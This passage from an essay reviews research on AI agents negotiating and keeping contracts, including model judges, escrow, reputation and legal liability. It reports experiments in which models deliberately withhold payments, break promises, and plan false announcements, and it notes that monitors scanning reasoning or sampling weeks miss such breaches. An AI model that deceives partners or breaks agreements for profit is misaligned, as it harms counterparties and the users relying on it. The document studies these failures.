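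*JudgeSense* found that rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and it classed the loss as practically important on two of them. Within a family of models, size did not predict stability. The task with ordered ratings was the least stable, which suggests caution about contract terms that need a rating, such as a bonus that depends on whether a logo is "good" or "excellent", although the items tested were not contracts.

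### The case for a model as interpreter, and the case against

A model can interpret a contract in seconds for very little money. A lawyer would cost too much for a contract worth $14 a week, so the realistic alternative to a model judge may be no judge. An imperfect judge can still be useful if it gets the easy cases right, because most of the dishonest claims it prevents may be easy to reject.

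Before signing, the parties can also describe a possible event to the model that will act as judge, ask how it would rule, and rewrite the clause if they don't like the answer. Courts rarely give such advance rulings. Being able to check beforehand also weakens the objection that models read words differently from people. If both parties know that the judge counts 3, 1, 5 as compliant, they can adjust the price to reflect this, even if the reading would seem odd to an outsider. But this argument fails if the users later take the dispute to court, where a human judge will read the text afresh.

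An answer given before signing is useful only if the judge will give the same answer later, so instability is a more serious problem here than in a model that only gives advice. The parties can reduce it by writing the judge's exact version and instructions into the contract. Fixing the instructions removes variation caused by their wording, but identical runs can still produce different answers.

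A dishonest agent could also use its access to the judge to test many versions of a clause, until it found one that looked harmless to its partner but that the judge would read in the dishonest agent's favour. *Prompting from the bench* mentions research that used an adversarial approach to expose unstable legal interpretations, so the danger is plausible. The partner can defend itself by putting its own questions to the same judge, if it thinks of the right ones.

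The judge may also share a party's biases. A judge built on the same model as the seller's agent may favor the seller's phrasing or misread an ambiguous word in the same way the agent does. One remedy is to choose a judge from a different maker, or to use several. In the test with 500 legal questions, most instability was specific to one model. All three models were unstable on only 24 questions, though that is about twice the 11.5 expected if their instability had been unrelated. Judges from different makers would therefore often be unstable on different questions, but they can still share a bias that makes them all wrong in the same way.

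A majority vote doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because adding two less stable models to the most stable one can make the verdict less predictable. The most stable model alone was unstable on only 10.6% of the questions. If the three models had been unstable independently of one another, at least two would have been unstable on about 27%, and on any of these the majority could change from one vote to the next. Disagreement among the models may be more useful as a warning that a clause needs revising, especially if it appears before anyone has signed.

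### Checks before signing

As a quick check, each agent can separately write down both parties' duties and what happens if something goes wrong, and then the two can compare answers. This is a stricter test than approving a summary, because an agent can approve a summary without noticing a mistake in it. Concrete questions work best. For example, the answer to "What does the caterer owe in week three if it delivered one pizza in week two?" is a number, so the agents can see at once whether they agree.

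An agent that plans to exploit an ambiguity may give a harmless restatement, but if the parties attach both restatements to the contract, that agent will find it harder to defend a different reading later. Matching restatements are not enough, because two copies of the same model may agree with each other and still disagree with the judge.

The parties can therefore test the judges too. They might write a few short cases, such as the four pizza deliveries above, and ask several judges to decide each one several times under two wordings of the instructions. Four cases, three judges, two wordings and ten runs make 240 short queries. With fewer runs, the parties are more likely to miss an unstable answer. If a judge gives the less common answer 20% of the time, five runs will all agree about a third of the time, and ten runs about 11% of the time.

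Two further tests come from *Generative Gap Filling*. The parties can ask the judge to decide a case without the contract, to see whether it already leans towards one answer. They can also reverse the term in question and ask again, as the researchers did when they rewrote contracts that favoured the buyer to favour the seller and kept the questions the same. If a judge's verdict on 3, 1, 5 stays the same after the parties replace "may deliver the following week" with "may not deliver the following week", the verdict does not depend on the sentence that should decide the case.

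The judge also needs testing in the software it will use for real decisions. *JudgeSense* found that a judge's decisions were less consistent when it ran inside an agent's software than when the researchers queried the model directly. Good results from direct queries may therefore overstate how predictable the judge will be once the contract is in force.

Neither ContractSim nor CT-Bench tested whether checks like these prevent disputes. The checks can also cover only cases that somebody thinks of before signing. If the oven breaks down and nobody considered that possibility, the judge will have to fill the gap unless the parties can renegotiate.

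## Whether agents keep agreements that nobody enforces

An agent can understand what a contract requires and still not do it. In CT-Bench, agents broke 32% of their promises when nothing enforced them. ContractSim's second stage tests longer agreements, in which both sides perform in instalments and no program collects what either side owes.

### The last payment

Suppose the customer in the $70 catering contract from the discussion of negotiation pays $12 in each of weeks 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and the last $10 in week 11. The caterer makes the last of its five deliveries in week 10. Each delivery costs the caterer $8 and is worth $21 to the customer, so if both sides keep the contract, the customer gains $35 and the caterer $30.

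By week 11 the customer has all the food. If it withholds the last $10, its gain rises to $45 and the caterer's falls to $20. The caterer cannot retaliate, because it has no deliveries left to hold back.

The original contract, which pays $14 in each of the first five payment weeks, avoids this problem. But it pays the caterer in full before the last delivery, and the caterer can then save $8 by not cooking.

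| What happens | Customer gains | Caterer gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides perform | $35 | $30 | $65 |
| $10 is due after the last delivery, and the customer withholds it | $45 | $20 | $65 |
| All payments come first, and the caterer skips the last delivery | $14 | $38 | $52 |

If the customer withholds the payment, $10 that would have gone to the caterer stays with the customer, and no value is lost overall. If the caterer skips the delivery, $13 of value is lost, because the customer loses food worth $21 and the caterer saves only $8. As long as payments and deliveries alternate, one side has to go last. The contract can only determine which side goes last and how much that side can gain by stopping early.

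Two selfish agents that looked far enough ahead would not trade at all. A caterer that expects the customer to withhold the last payment has no reason to make the last delivery. A customer that foresees this has no reason to pay in week 9, so the caterer has no reason to deliver in week 8, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier week back to week 1. Game theorists call this backward induction. Refusing to trade would cost the pair the whole $65, so even an agent that breaks its word at the end does much better than one that never trades.

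### Three scripted partners

Sajja and colleagues tested how models perform contracts separately from how they negotiate them, by giving the agents 180 ready-made contracts. For each of the four environments with randomness, they used a search program to find the quantities, prices and payments that gave the two sides the largest combined gain at each of five levels of difficulty. They reused the terms from the low-randomness environments for the two environments without randomness. They then combined each set of terms with six selections of clauses about short deliveries. Every contract also allowed a party to stop performing once the other side had breached it.

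The models dealt with scripted partners instead of each other, so every model faced the same behaviour. There were three scripts:

- A rational complier earns as much as it can while keeping the contract. As a customer, it makes every payment on schedule, even if no food arrives.
- A rational exploiter does whatever would pay best against a rational complier. As a customer it never pays, and as a caterer it never buys ingredients or cooks.
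- A conditional complier behaves like a rational complier until it sees a breach, and then stops performing for good.

Each of three models plays two roles against each of three scripts under 180 contracts, which gives 3,240 games. Pairing the scripts with one another adds 1,620, for a total of 4,860.

The conditional complier is the most informative partner because it cooperates as long as the model does, so a model that breaches first cannot be acting in self-defense.

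### How often the models breached

The table shows how often each agent broke an agreement before its conditionally complying partner had, and the agent's average gain compared with having no deal.

| Agent | Breached as customer | Gain as customer | Breached as caterer | Gain as caterer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | $147 | 41.7% | $54 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | $156 | 16.1% | $41 |
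| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | $166 | 28.9% | $55 |
| Scripted conditional complier | 0% | $144 | 2.8% | $49 |

Claude was the most reliable of the three models as a customer and the least reliable as a caterer, so a single trustworthiness score for a model would be misleading.

Like the customer in the example, GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid until all the food had arrived and then withheld the final payment. It still met its obligations in 83% of the weeks before any breach by the caterer, about the same rate as an agent that skips one payment in six. A monitor that checked a random week would usually find nothing wrong.

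The models' extra earnings came from these breaches. When Sajja and colleagues excluded what each agent gained by breaking the contract, every model earned less than the scripted complier in both roles.

Caterers could gain by stopping deliveries early. In one published example, a Claude Opus 5 caterer made its deliveries until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then stopped for that reason. Some of the contracts gave caterers a strong incentive to do this. One requires the same $36 worth of food in every production week, but schedules payments of $62, $68, $12, $31, $1 and $6. After week 7, the caterer has received $173 of the $180. The two remaining deliveries would cost it about $48 at average prices and be worth $140 to the customer, but if the caterer stops, the customer can only withhold the last $7.

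The search program that wrote these terms treated compliance by both sides as certain, so it did nothing to avoid paying the caterer so early. In the scripts' results, a caterer that took the first payment from a conditional complier and never cooked anything gained $56 on average, compared with $49 for one that performed the contract. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that refusing to continue after a breach gave customers little protection. A more careful payment schedule might have reduced the caterers' breach rates without any change in the models.

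The agents were better at protecting themselves than at keeping their word. When a partner exploited them, they nearly always stopped doing their part eventually, but some took longer than others. In the role of a caterer that never got paid, GPT-5.6 Sol spent nothing on ingredients, while Gemini lost $11 on average and Claude lost $20 before giving up.

### Whether the contracts were too hard to keep

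A caterer can fail to deliver because its ingredients spoiled or never arrived. Sajja and colleagues compared contracts with different satisfaction probabilities to check whether such difficulties caused most breaches. Breaches were about as common at 95% as at 55%, even though the 95% contracts should have been much easier to keep, which suggests that difficulty was not the main cause. Adding clauses that excused some short deliveries also made little difference.

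Difficulty cannot explain the customers' breaches, because a customer only has to make payments already in the schedule. For caterers, the scripted agent's low breach rate, 5 of 180 contracts, shows that a good planner could usually comply. That rate may overstate how easy compliance was, though, because it is lower than the contracts' satisfaction probabilities would suggest. The main games used a single random seed, so the low rate may be due to luck.

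Sajja and colleagues used the agents' written reasoning to classify broken agreements. Besides the few cases of misread terms, they separated failures of planning from deliberate breaches, in which the agent knowingly did less than it owed in order to profit. The last column of the table shows how many of each model's 180 games contained a breach classified as deliberate, calculated from their percentages.

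| Role | Model | Breaches classified | Deliberate | Failed planning | Games with a deliberate breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Claude Opus 5 | 48 | 89.6% | 0% | 43 |
| Customer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80 | 96.3% | 0% | 77 |
| Customer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 99 | 94.9% | 0% | 94 |
| Caterer | Claude Opus 5 | 75 | 89.3% | 9.3% | 67 |
| Caterer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29 | 27.6% | 65.5% | 8 |
| Caterer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 50.0% | 31.8% | 22 |

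On average, 93.6% of the customers' classified breaches and 55.6% of the caterers' were deliberate. Gemini's failures as a caterer were mostly unintentional, because it tried to deliver but ran short of ingredients or money. It deliberately broke a contract in only 8 games. The difficulty of the contract doesn't explain the overall pattern, but weak planning explains a large part of it for Gemini.

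This analysis is preliminary. One model labelled each breach once, and the researchers excluded breaches without usable reasoning, including 63 of the 162 that GPT-5.6 Sol committed as a customer. If the excluded breaches were like the rest, GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately withheld money in about 154 of its 180 games. An agent's written reasoning may also not reflect what produced its decision. But paying in full until the last delivery and then stopping is hard to explain as an accident.

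### Promises assigned to the models

The agents in this stage had not negotiated their contracts, although they were told they had. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, assigned promises to models in a similar way. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six one-round games with three to five players. In the prompt, the researchers told the model what it had publicly announced, summarised the other players' announcements, and asked for its actual move. The other players existed only as announcements, and the researchers tested every possible combination of them.

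The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average. Rates ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and hardly changed with group size. Qwen3-30B also played CT-Bench, where it broke 94% of its promises, more than any other model. A model's record in one game can therefore be a very poor guide to its behaviour in another.

Some of these departures hurt no one. In one game, three fishermen can each catch up to five fish, but if together they take more than nine, the lake collapses and they all get nothing. Suppose the model has announced five and the other two have announced three each. If everyone keeps their word, the total is 11 and the lake collapses, but if the model takes three instead, each fisherman gets three fish. An honest agent would never have announced five here, but once the model has done so, nobody would want it to keep its promise.

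Shi and colleagues therefore divided the departures into four types by their effect on the model's own payoff and on the group. Models departed from the agreement in 72.9% of the scenarios where they could gain without harming the group, and in 38.4% of those where they could gain at the group's expense. They did so less often when departing would help only the group (27.7%) or neither the group nor themselves (19.3%). Gaining at the group's expense is closest to what most people mean by breaking a promise for selfish reasons, and its rate is well below the headline rate.

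The main objection to the experiment is that the models never made these promises. A person told "you announced that you would catch five fish" may feel no obligation if they don't remember saying so. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would have the same opportunities to deviate. They argue that models that break assigned commitments would probably break their own too.

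A simple calculation suggests that the objection matters. A player has two options in three of the games and six in the other three. Since the experiment covers every announcement equally, an agent that ignored its own announcement would contradict it half the time in the first three games and five sixths of the time in the others. That is 66.7% overall if each game counts equally. GPT-5-mini's rate was exactly 66.7% at all three group sizes, and several other models came close. These results are consistent with models treating the announcement as irrelevant when choosing the best move, and they are weak evidence of how a model treats a commitment it has made itself.

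The models' explanations are consistent with this. GPT-5.1 scored 20,428 departures for signs that the model knew it was contradicting its announcement. For most models, most departures showed little or no awareness, and many explanations did not mention the announcement. This is weak evidence about what the models noticed, because the prompt asked for only brief reasoning. But a monitor searching an agent's explanations for words such as "lie" or "betray" would miss many broken promises.

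### Promises the models made themselves

In a second experiment, models chose their own announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five that played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round:

1. Every agent wrote a private plan stating what it would do and what it would tell the others.
2. The agents made public announcements in turn, so that later speakers had heard the earlier ones.
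3. Each agent privately chose its action.
4. The agents saw everyone's announcements, actions and payoffs, and rated how much they trusted each of the others.

The models were unreliable even when they made their own promises. When all five agents were copies of the same model, GPT-5.2 broke its promises 15.3% to 96.7% of the time, Llama 10.2% to 98.6%, and Claude 0% to 61.9%, depending on the game.

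In the conditions with the most broken promises, over 90% of the breaches were planned, meaning that the agent's private plan was to announce one action and take another. GPT-5.2 was an exception in a game where everyone suffers a large loss unless at least one player bears a cost. Only 4.5% of its breaches there were planned, which suggests that it usually changed its plan after the others said what they intended to do.

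The set-up may have encouraged planned deception. The prompt for the private plan had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which hints that the two might differ. The software showed the agent its plan again before its announcement and before its action, making it easier to follow through. The experiment shows that these models can carry out a planned deception over several steps, but they might plan deception less often without this prompting.

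The effect of a broken announcement also depends on what the agent does instead. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish brings 10 points of enjoyment and adds 8 to the bill, while a cheap one brings 5 and adds 2. Each diner gets 3 points if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But a diner always does better by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order, because the others pay most of its cost.

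GPT-5.2 and Llama had almost the same breach rates in this game, 96.7% and 98.4%. The GPT agents ordered the expensive dish every time and got 2 points each. In nearly every round, the Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so they cooperated almost perfectly and averaged 2.99 points.

Honesty doesn't guarantee cooperation either. When Claude and GPT agents played this game together, about 90% of their first announcements were false promises to order cheaply. By the fourth round, they all truthfully announced the expensive dish. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale as they learned to predict each other, but they never took the better deal available and earned 2 points each throughout.

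### When agents disagree about what a promise means

The largest losses in *When Agents Lie* occurred in mixed groups. When one Llama agent played the diner's dilemma with four GPT agents and announced first, it averaged 0.82 points a round and the GPT agents averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, Llama averaged 0.02 and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten, even though Llama saw the results after every round.

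A diner who orders the cheap dish while the four others order the expensive one gets −1.8 points, and the others get 3.2 each. The averages are consistent with the majority always ordering the expensive dish and Llama ordering the cheap one in about half of the rounds with Claude and about 30% of the rounds with GPT.

Shi and colleagues attribute this to the models treating announcements differently. Llama seems to treat them as commitments, so it orders cheaply when the others say they will do the same. GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding. Llama also did worse when it announced last, after hearing the others, scoring 0.23 with GPT agents and −0.10 with Claude agents. This fits the explanation, since an agent that believes false promises loses more when it hears more of them.

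But a group of five Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so they did not treat their own announcements as binding. Llama may have lost partly because it tends to choose the cheap dish whatever its partners announce. An experiment could separate this tendency from misplaced trust by giving Llama the same scripted partners with and without their announcements. If Llama still ordered the cheap dish without hearing any announcements, misplaced trust would not be the reason.

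Even if the explanation is right, it applies to some situations more than others. The gap was much smaller in the public goods game, where it was at most 0.45 points, and it was below 0.40 in several other games. Trusting an announcement hurts an agent most when it leads the agent to do something that directly benefits whoever made the announcement.

An announcement also differs from a contract in that nobody has to accept it and it doesn't specify what the speaker gets in return. Two agents that have both signed a text saying "each of us will order the cheap dish" may be less likely to disagree about whether it binds them. Agents can still break explicit terms, as some did deliberately in ContractSim, but those agents mostly understood what they owed.

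### When talk works without enforcement

Unenforced promises may still be useful despite these results. In GovSim, a benchmark that Piatti and colleagues created in 2024, agents overused a shared resource more when they could not talk to one another. However, the models were much older than those in ContractSim, and conversation may have helped the agents work out a sustainable limit as well as promise to respect it.

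In CT-Bench, a newer example, both players finished in most games on the boards where each needed the other's chips, with only promises to rely on. Neither could finish alone, so exchanging promises made cooperation possible for many pairs.

Promises should be easiest to keep when an agent gains nothing by breaking them. The weakest link, one of the games in *When Agents Lie*, comes close to this. Each of five players chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three points for every unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus two for every unit of its own. If everyone chooses 5, each gets 5 points, and a player that drops to 4 gets only 4. An agent that expects the others to keep a promise of full effort therefore does best by keeping it too.

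Claude kept its word in all 1,000 decisions in this game. Llama's breach rate fell from 72% in the first round to 10% in the last, and GPT-5.2's fell from 57% to 11%. The results suggest that models which readily break promises in other games can become fairly reliable when honesty benefits them. Because all the groups made announcements, the experiment cannot show how much the announcements helped.

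Many real agreements contain some terms that both sides want to keep and others that one side would gain by breaking. A buyer and a seller both want the lorry to come at the agreed time, but each would gain by changing the price in its own favour. Agents could reserve enforcement for the second kind of term, such as a large payment due after the last delivery.

### Whether breach is a fault when the instructions ask for profit

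A model that withholds a payment may be following its instructions. ContractSim instructed the customer to perform the contract "in a way that maximizes your private utility", defined as its remaining money plus the value of its meals. The instructions allowed a payment of $0 and did not state that the contract was binding. The game ended after week 11, and a customer that paid the last $10 would have scored lower on the only measure in its instructions. The two studies of announcements also told models to maximise their payout.

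On this view, a breach shows that the model followed its instructions and understood the game. The scripted complier earned less because its designers programmed it to keep the contract, while the language models had no such rule. Bluffing in poker does not make someone a liar, and a model that recognises an economic game may reasonably assume similar conventions apply.

However, the instructions told the agents to "perform the contract", and a manager who asks an employee to keep catering costs down does not usually want them to refuse to pay for food that has arrived. The worker in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example walks around the vase although nobody mentioned it. An agent could similarly take it for granted that it should keep agreements, especially since the user may lose a supplier or end up in court if it doesn't.

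The instructions alone did not determine whether the models paid as agreed, and models evidently differ in how they weigh an agreement against a goal. All three received the same instructions, but Claude Opus 5 paid as agreed in nearly three quarters of its games as a customer, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in a tenth.

Economists sometimes defend breaking a contract if keeping it would cost more than it is worth and the party that breaks it compensates the other. Withholding a payment cannot meet this test, because paying only moves money from one party to the other. A caterer's breach might meet it when ingredients are very expensive, but ContractSim gives the caterer no way to pay compensation.

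The experiments therefore show what these models do by default, when a user sets a goal and says nothing about keeping agreements. This matters because many users will give agents short instructions like these. Telling the models not to be the first to breach made breaches much rarer but did not stop them altogether.

Sajja and colleagues also argue that keeping a contract can be rational for a selfish agent even if nobody enforces it. They draw on the theory of resolute choice, in which an agent picks the best complete plan at the start and then follows it, even if a different action would later benefit it more. Suppose the caterer can tell what the customer is planning, perhaps from its past conduct or by simulating it. The caterer will refuse to sign if the customer plans never to pay, so the customer will gain nothing, whereas a customer that plans to comply will gain $35. A resolute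 customer therefore chooses to comply and does not reconsider in week 11.

They acknowledge that this reasoning doesn't rule out small breaches near the end. A caterer that knows the customer will withhold the last $10 still gains $20 from the contract, so it would still sign. It can try to avoid this loss by asking for $14 in each of the first five payment weeks. But then the caterer has the whole $70 before the last delivery, and the customer has to trust it to cook.

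## Enforcing agreements and changing them when circumstances change

The customer and the caterer could solve the last-move problem by leaving the last $10 with a third party, which pays the caterer once the food has arrived. Neither side then has to trust the other to perform last, but someone still has to check whether the food came. Other incentives to comply also depend on observation, though of different things.

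| Method | What somebody has to observe | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic execution | The event that triggers a payment | The program has no record of the event, or carries out a mistaken term |
| Deposits and penalties | Whether a party breached | The arbiter makes a mistake, or an honest party cannot afford the deposit |
| Repeated dealings | How this partner behaved last time | Another contract is unlikely, or one breach is worth more than all of them |
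| Reputation | How an agent treated others, and that it is the same agent | Reports are missing or false, or the agent comes back under a new name |
| Legal liability | The breach, and the person or company behind the agent | The claim is worth less than it costs to bring |
| Instructions to the agent | The instructions, if the other side is to rely on them | The model ignores them, or the user rewrites them |

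### Escrow and deposits

Automatic execution was easy in CoopEval and CT-Bench because the software recorded every action and chip, but a soup delivery leaves no such record. If the third party waits for the customer to confirm that the food arrived, the customer can refuse to confirm as easily as it could have refused to pay. If the third party takes the caterer's word, the caterer can claim a delivery it never made. A default rule helps. For example, the money could go to the caterer unless the customer sends evidence within two days that the food didn't arrive. A judge then has to decide only the contested cases.

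A deposit is money that a party loses if it breaches. Suppose an arbiter catches 90% of customers that withhold the last $10, but also wrongly penalises 5% of customers that paid. On average, a customer that withholds gains $10 and loses 90% of the deposit, while an honest one loses 5% of it. A customer does better by paying if the difference, 85% of the deposit, is more than $10, so the deposit has to be about $12. Honest customers then lose an average of about 60 cents per contract because of the arbiter's mistakes.

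Deposits can also stop honest parties from performing. In ContractSim's poorer environment with high randomness, the caterer starts with $20 and needs $24 on average to order enough to guarantee the first delivery. If the customer pays $12 in week 1, the caterer has $32 and can usually afford that order. A $10 deposit would leave it with $22, which is usually not enough.

### When another contract is at stake

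Agents that deal with each other repeatedly don't need a third party to enforce their contracts. If one breaches a contract, the other penalizes it by refusing the next one. Each agent only has to remember how their last contract went.

Sajja and Zimmermann derive the condition under which this is enough. Let *R* be what a party gains from a contract when both sides comply, *T* what it gains from its most profitable breach, and *P* what it gains when neither side performs. Let *δ* be the chance that the same two parties will make another contract after this one. They comply until one of them breaches, and after that neither ever performs again. A party that always complies can expect

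*R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *δ*)

and a party that breaches now can expect *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Compliance is at least as good if

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

In the $70 catering contract, the customer gains $35 by complying, $45 by withholding the last $10, and nothing without a deal. The condition is therefore *δ* ≥ 10/45, so the customer does better to pay if the chance of another contract is at least about 22%.

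The caterer needs no such incentive under this payment schedule, because skipping the last delivery would save it $8 on ingredients but the customer would then withhold $10. The table shows how each side's temptation to break the agreement differs under other schedules, for a total price of $70.

| Last payment | Chance of another contract needed for the customer to comply | Chance needed for the caterer to comply |
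|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | 21% |
| $4 | 10% | 12% |
| $10 | 22% | 0% |
| $35 | 50% | 0% |

With a last payment of $4, the customer could gain $4 by withholding it and the caterer could gain $4 by skipping the last delivery. These gains are small enough that a 12% chance of another contract is enough to deter both. Agents could make this adjustment themselves while negotiating, at no cost.

The calculation makes the strong assumptions that both parties notice every breach, value future contracts equally and never know which contract will be their last. If they do know, the backward induction from the previous section applies to the series of contracts. The contracts must also stay about the same size. A customer that gains $35 from each ordinary contract, and one day has the chance to withhold $100, needs a 74% chance of further dealings to make paying worthwhile.

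The threat also has to be credible. A caterer that lost the last $10 still gained $20 from the contract, so refusing all future business would cost it money too. In Sajja and Zimmermann's proof, refusing is the caterer's best response because it expects the customer never to perform again. A real caterer might prefer to carry on and ask for payment in advance, but then the customer would still gain $35 from every later contract and lose nothing for having withheld the $10.

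Reputation lets partners the agent has never met penalize it for a breach. If a breach has probability *r* of entering a record that all later partners can see, the customer's condition becomes *δ* ≥ 10/(10 + 35*r*), where *δ* is now the chance of a contract with anyone. The customer needs a 36% chance of another contract if half of all breaches reach the record, and a 59% chance if a fifth do. An agent with many possible partners may easily meet these conditions if it cannot shed its record. Chan and colleagues warn of Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many false identities. Such a person could escape bad reports and also file false ones against a competitor.

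Even a reliable record of past behavior helps only if agents respond to it sensibly. In CoopEval, reputation raised cooperation far less than repeated play did, even though no agent could hide its past.

### Telling agents to comply

The easiest method is to ask the model to keep the contract. Sajja and Zimmermann reran the performance stage of ContractSim with one extra instruction at a time. In one version, they told the model to avoid "unilaterally violating the contract" and to plan ahead so that it would never be forced to. In another, they told it that the game was repeated and that a violation might lose it future contracts with the same partner. The partner was again the scripted conditional complier.

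Both instructions made the models less likely to breach first. They did so in 16% to 90% of games without the instructions, depending on the model and its role, and in 2.8% to 13.1% with them. An instruction to plan ahead and consider several possible outcomes had no significant effect by itself, which fits the earlier evidence that most breaches were deliberate.

Compliance reduced the models' earnings. As customers, they earned about as much as the scripted complier, since most of their advantage had come from not paying. Gemini 3.6 Flash seemed to do better than the script only because it still breached some contracts. As caterers, the models earned substantially less than the script. A caterer must decide how much to buy as well as whether to comply, and the models may have bought more than they needed to be safe.

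These were sentences in a prompt, and no institution backed them. Each game used a new agent, and there was no second contract to lose. The sentence about repetition didn't state how likely another contract was or what it would be worth, so an agent could not have checked whether complying was in its interest. Some models may have reasoned that future business was worth protecting, while others may have taken the sentence as a hint that the user wanted them to comply. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling agents that another contract is 5% likely in some games and 90% likely in others. Only an agent that weighs future business should behave differently between the two.

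The user who writes the instructions may also gain from a breach. Sajja and Zimmermann conclude that real institutional incentives will be necessary, because otherwise people as well as agents may favour defection for profit. An instruction to comply protects the other side only if that side can be sure the instruction exists. The certification that Chan and colleagues propose might provide this assurance. A certifier would verify claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy it has, and withdraw the certificate if they stopped being true. Certification could perhaps also cover a claim that an agent's instructions forbid breach, although the user could then no longer change them unnoticed.

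### Making someone answer for the agent

A court cannot fine a language model, so legal enforcement has to reach a person or a company. In the United States, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law. Section 14 provides that the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract by interacting, even if no individual knew about or reviewed the terms. A user therefore cannot escape a contract merely because only software saw it. Section 14 leaves the content of the contract, including the meaning of ambiguous clauses, to ordinary contract law. Chan and colleagues still list as an open question when commitments between agents should be legally enforceable.

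A claimant also needs to know whom to sue. Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for verifying who a person or company is and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a register links a number plate to a car's owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private, revealing it only for a legal claim and telling the other agent only that a real person is responsible. The link could also serve as evidence that the agent made the contract on that person's behalf. Responsibility may still be divided, for example among an employee who used the agent, a manager who reviewed its actions and the company that employs them both.

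Even then, nobody will sue over $10. The law deters large breaches better than small ones, and it would not deter withholding the final payment in the catering contract. If a company's agents withheld $10 from each of 10,000 caterers, the company would keep $100,000. A joint claim might then be worthwhile if the caterers could find one another.

*PACT* (Sharma, 2026) proposes writing liability into the contract itself. It is an individual proposal for an internet specification, with experimental status, and not an agreed standard. Sharma observes that existing specifications let agents prove their identity, delegate authority, record their actions and move money, but none makes one party financially liable to another for failing to deliver a result. In the proposed format, a contract is a signed data record that names the parties, the scope of the work, the price and how to verify the result.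 It must also contain liability terms signed by both sides, which carry over to subcontracts. If a caterer's agent hired another agent to make the soup, the chain of contracts would show who is liable to whom if the soup was not delivered.

Chan and colleagues also propose rollbacks, tools that void or undo what an agent has done. A rollback could recover money that an agent sent by mistake, but not a meal that somebody has eaten. Rollbacks also conflict with commitment, because a payment that the payer can undo is hardly better than a promise to pay. An escrow service would have to confirm that the customer could no longer take the money back before telling the caterer to start cooking.

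### Checking the incentives before signing

Agents could avoid some enforcement problems by finding them before they sign. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Sharma's proposal, presents a programming language for this purpose. The language builds on choreographic programming, in which one program describes a whole exchange and a compiler splits it into a separate program for each party. The compiler matches every message one party sends with a step in which the other receives it, so the parties never get stuck waiting for each other.

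An ordinary choreography doesn't explain why a selfish agent would follow it. Gopinathan and colleagues illustrate this with the sale of a book. The buyer sends a title, the seller answers with a price, and the buyer accepts if the price is within its budget. Their language adds three things to this script:

- It marks the price and the buyer's answer as free choices instead of fixed calculations.
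- It states what each party values, such as the quality of the book. The statement does not say how much, since no sensible negotiator would reveal that honestly.
- It marks facts that neither party controls, such as how good the book actually is, so that each agent can fill in its own beliefs about them.

Together these turn the script into a formal game that an agent can analyse. The researchers built a program that works out how each party should act, given what that party believes about the other's reasoning. A naive buyer takes a high price as a sign of high quality and accepts it. A seller that expects this charges a high price for any book, good or bad. As the program lets the buyer reason about the seller in more depth, the buyer relies less on price as a sign of quality.

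If agents wrote the catering contract in this language, the payment in week 11 would appear as a choice by the customer, and analysis could show that a selfish customer would withhold it. The caterer could then ask for a smaller last payment or for escrow. Writing the contract this way wouldn't itself force the customer to pay the $10, though, and Gopinathan and colleagues describe no penalty for an agent that departs from the agreed script. They call the work preliminary and have not yet proved that the translation into games is correct.

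They also argue that a negotiation must produce a formal object, because natural-language agreements are ambiguous and unenforceable. That is too strong as a general claim, since courts enforce natural-language contracts every day.

### Clauses for foreseeable trouble

Contracts between agents may also have to change, because prices rise, deliveries fail and people change their minds. If the parties can foresee an event, they can agree on a response when they sign. ContractSim's software supports the four kinds of clause mentioned earlier, which cover substituting dishes, deducting from a payment, rolling a shortfall over into the next delivery, and the right to stop performing after a breach (a "grim trigger").

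Sajja and Zimmermann's sample contract lets a caterer substitute one dish for another. The caterer owes two pizzas, two pastas and two soups each production week, and must deliver at least one of each. Above that minimum, one pizza counts as two pastas or four soups. If the caterer is one tomato short and can make only one soup, it can send a third pasta in place of the second soup and still comply in full, because a pasta counts for more than a soup. If the replacement falls short of the total, it earns no credit.

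Payment deduction protects the customer only up to the amount of the next payment. In the same contract, a pizza costs $10 and the customer owes $31 in week 7 and $1 in week 9. If a pizza is missing in week 6, the customer can deduct the full $10 from the week 7 payment. If one is missing in week 8, the customer can deduct $1 from the week 9 payment and loses the right to the other $9. The clause therefore needs a payment schedule that leaves enough money to deduct.

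How Sajja and Zimmermann selected their test contracts suggests that this matters. They attached every combination of substitution, deduction and rollover to each set of terms, which gave 240 contracts. All but 18 were mutually beneficial, and those 18 all allowed a deduction without a rollover. Under such a clause, the caterer doesn't have to make up the missing dishes, so it may gain by leaving out a dish whenever the next payment is small.

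The negotiating models had left out clauses about short deliveries, although calculations with full information showed that such clauses could give the parties more at the same level of reliability. The researchers then added a sentence about the risk of default to each agent's instructions, followed by the advice "Consider adding contingency clauses." The agents added significantly more such clauses, but the contracts became hardly any more reliable or complete.

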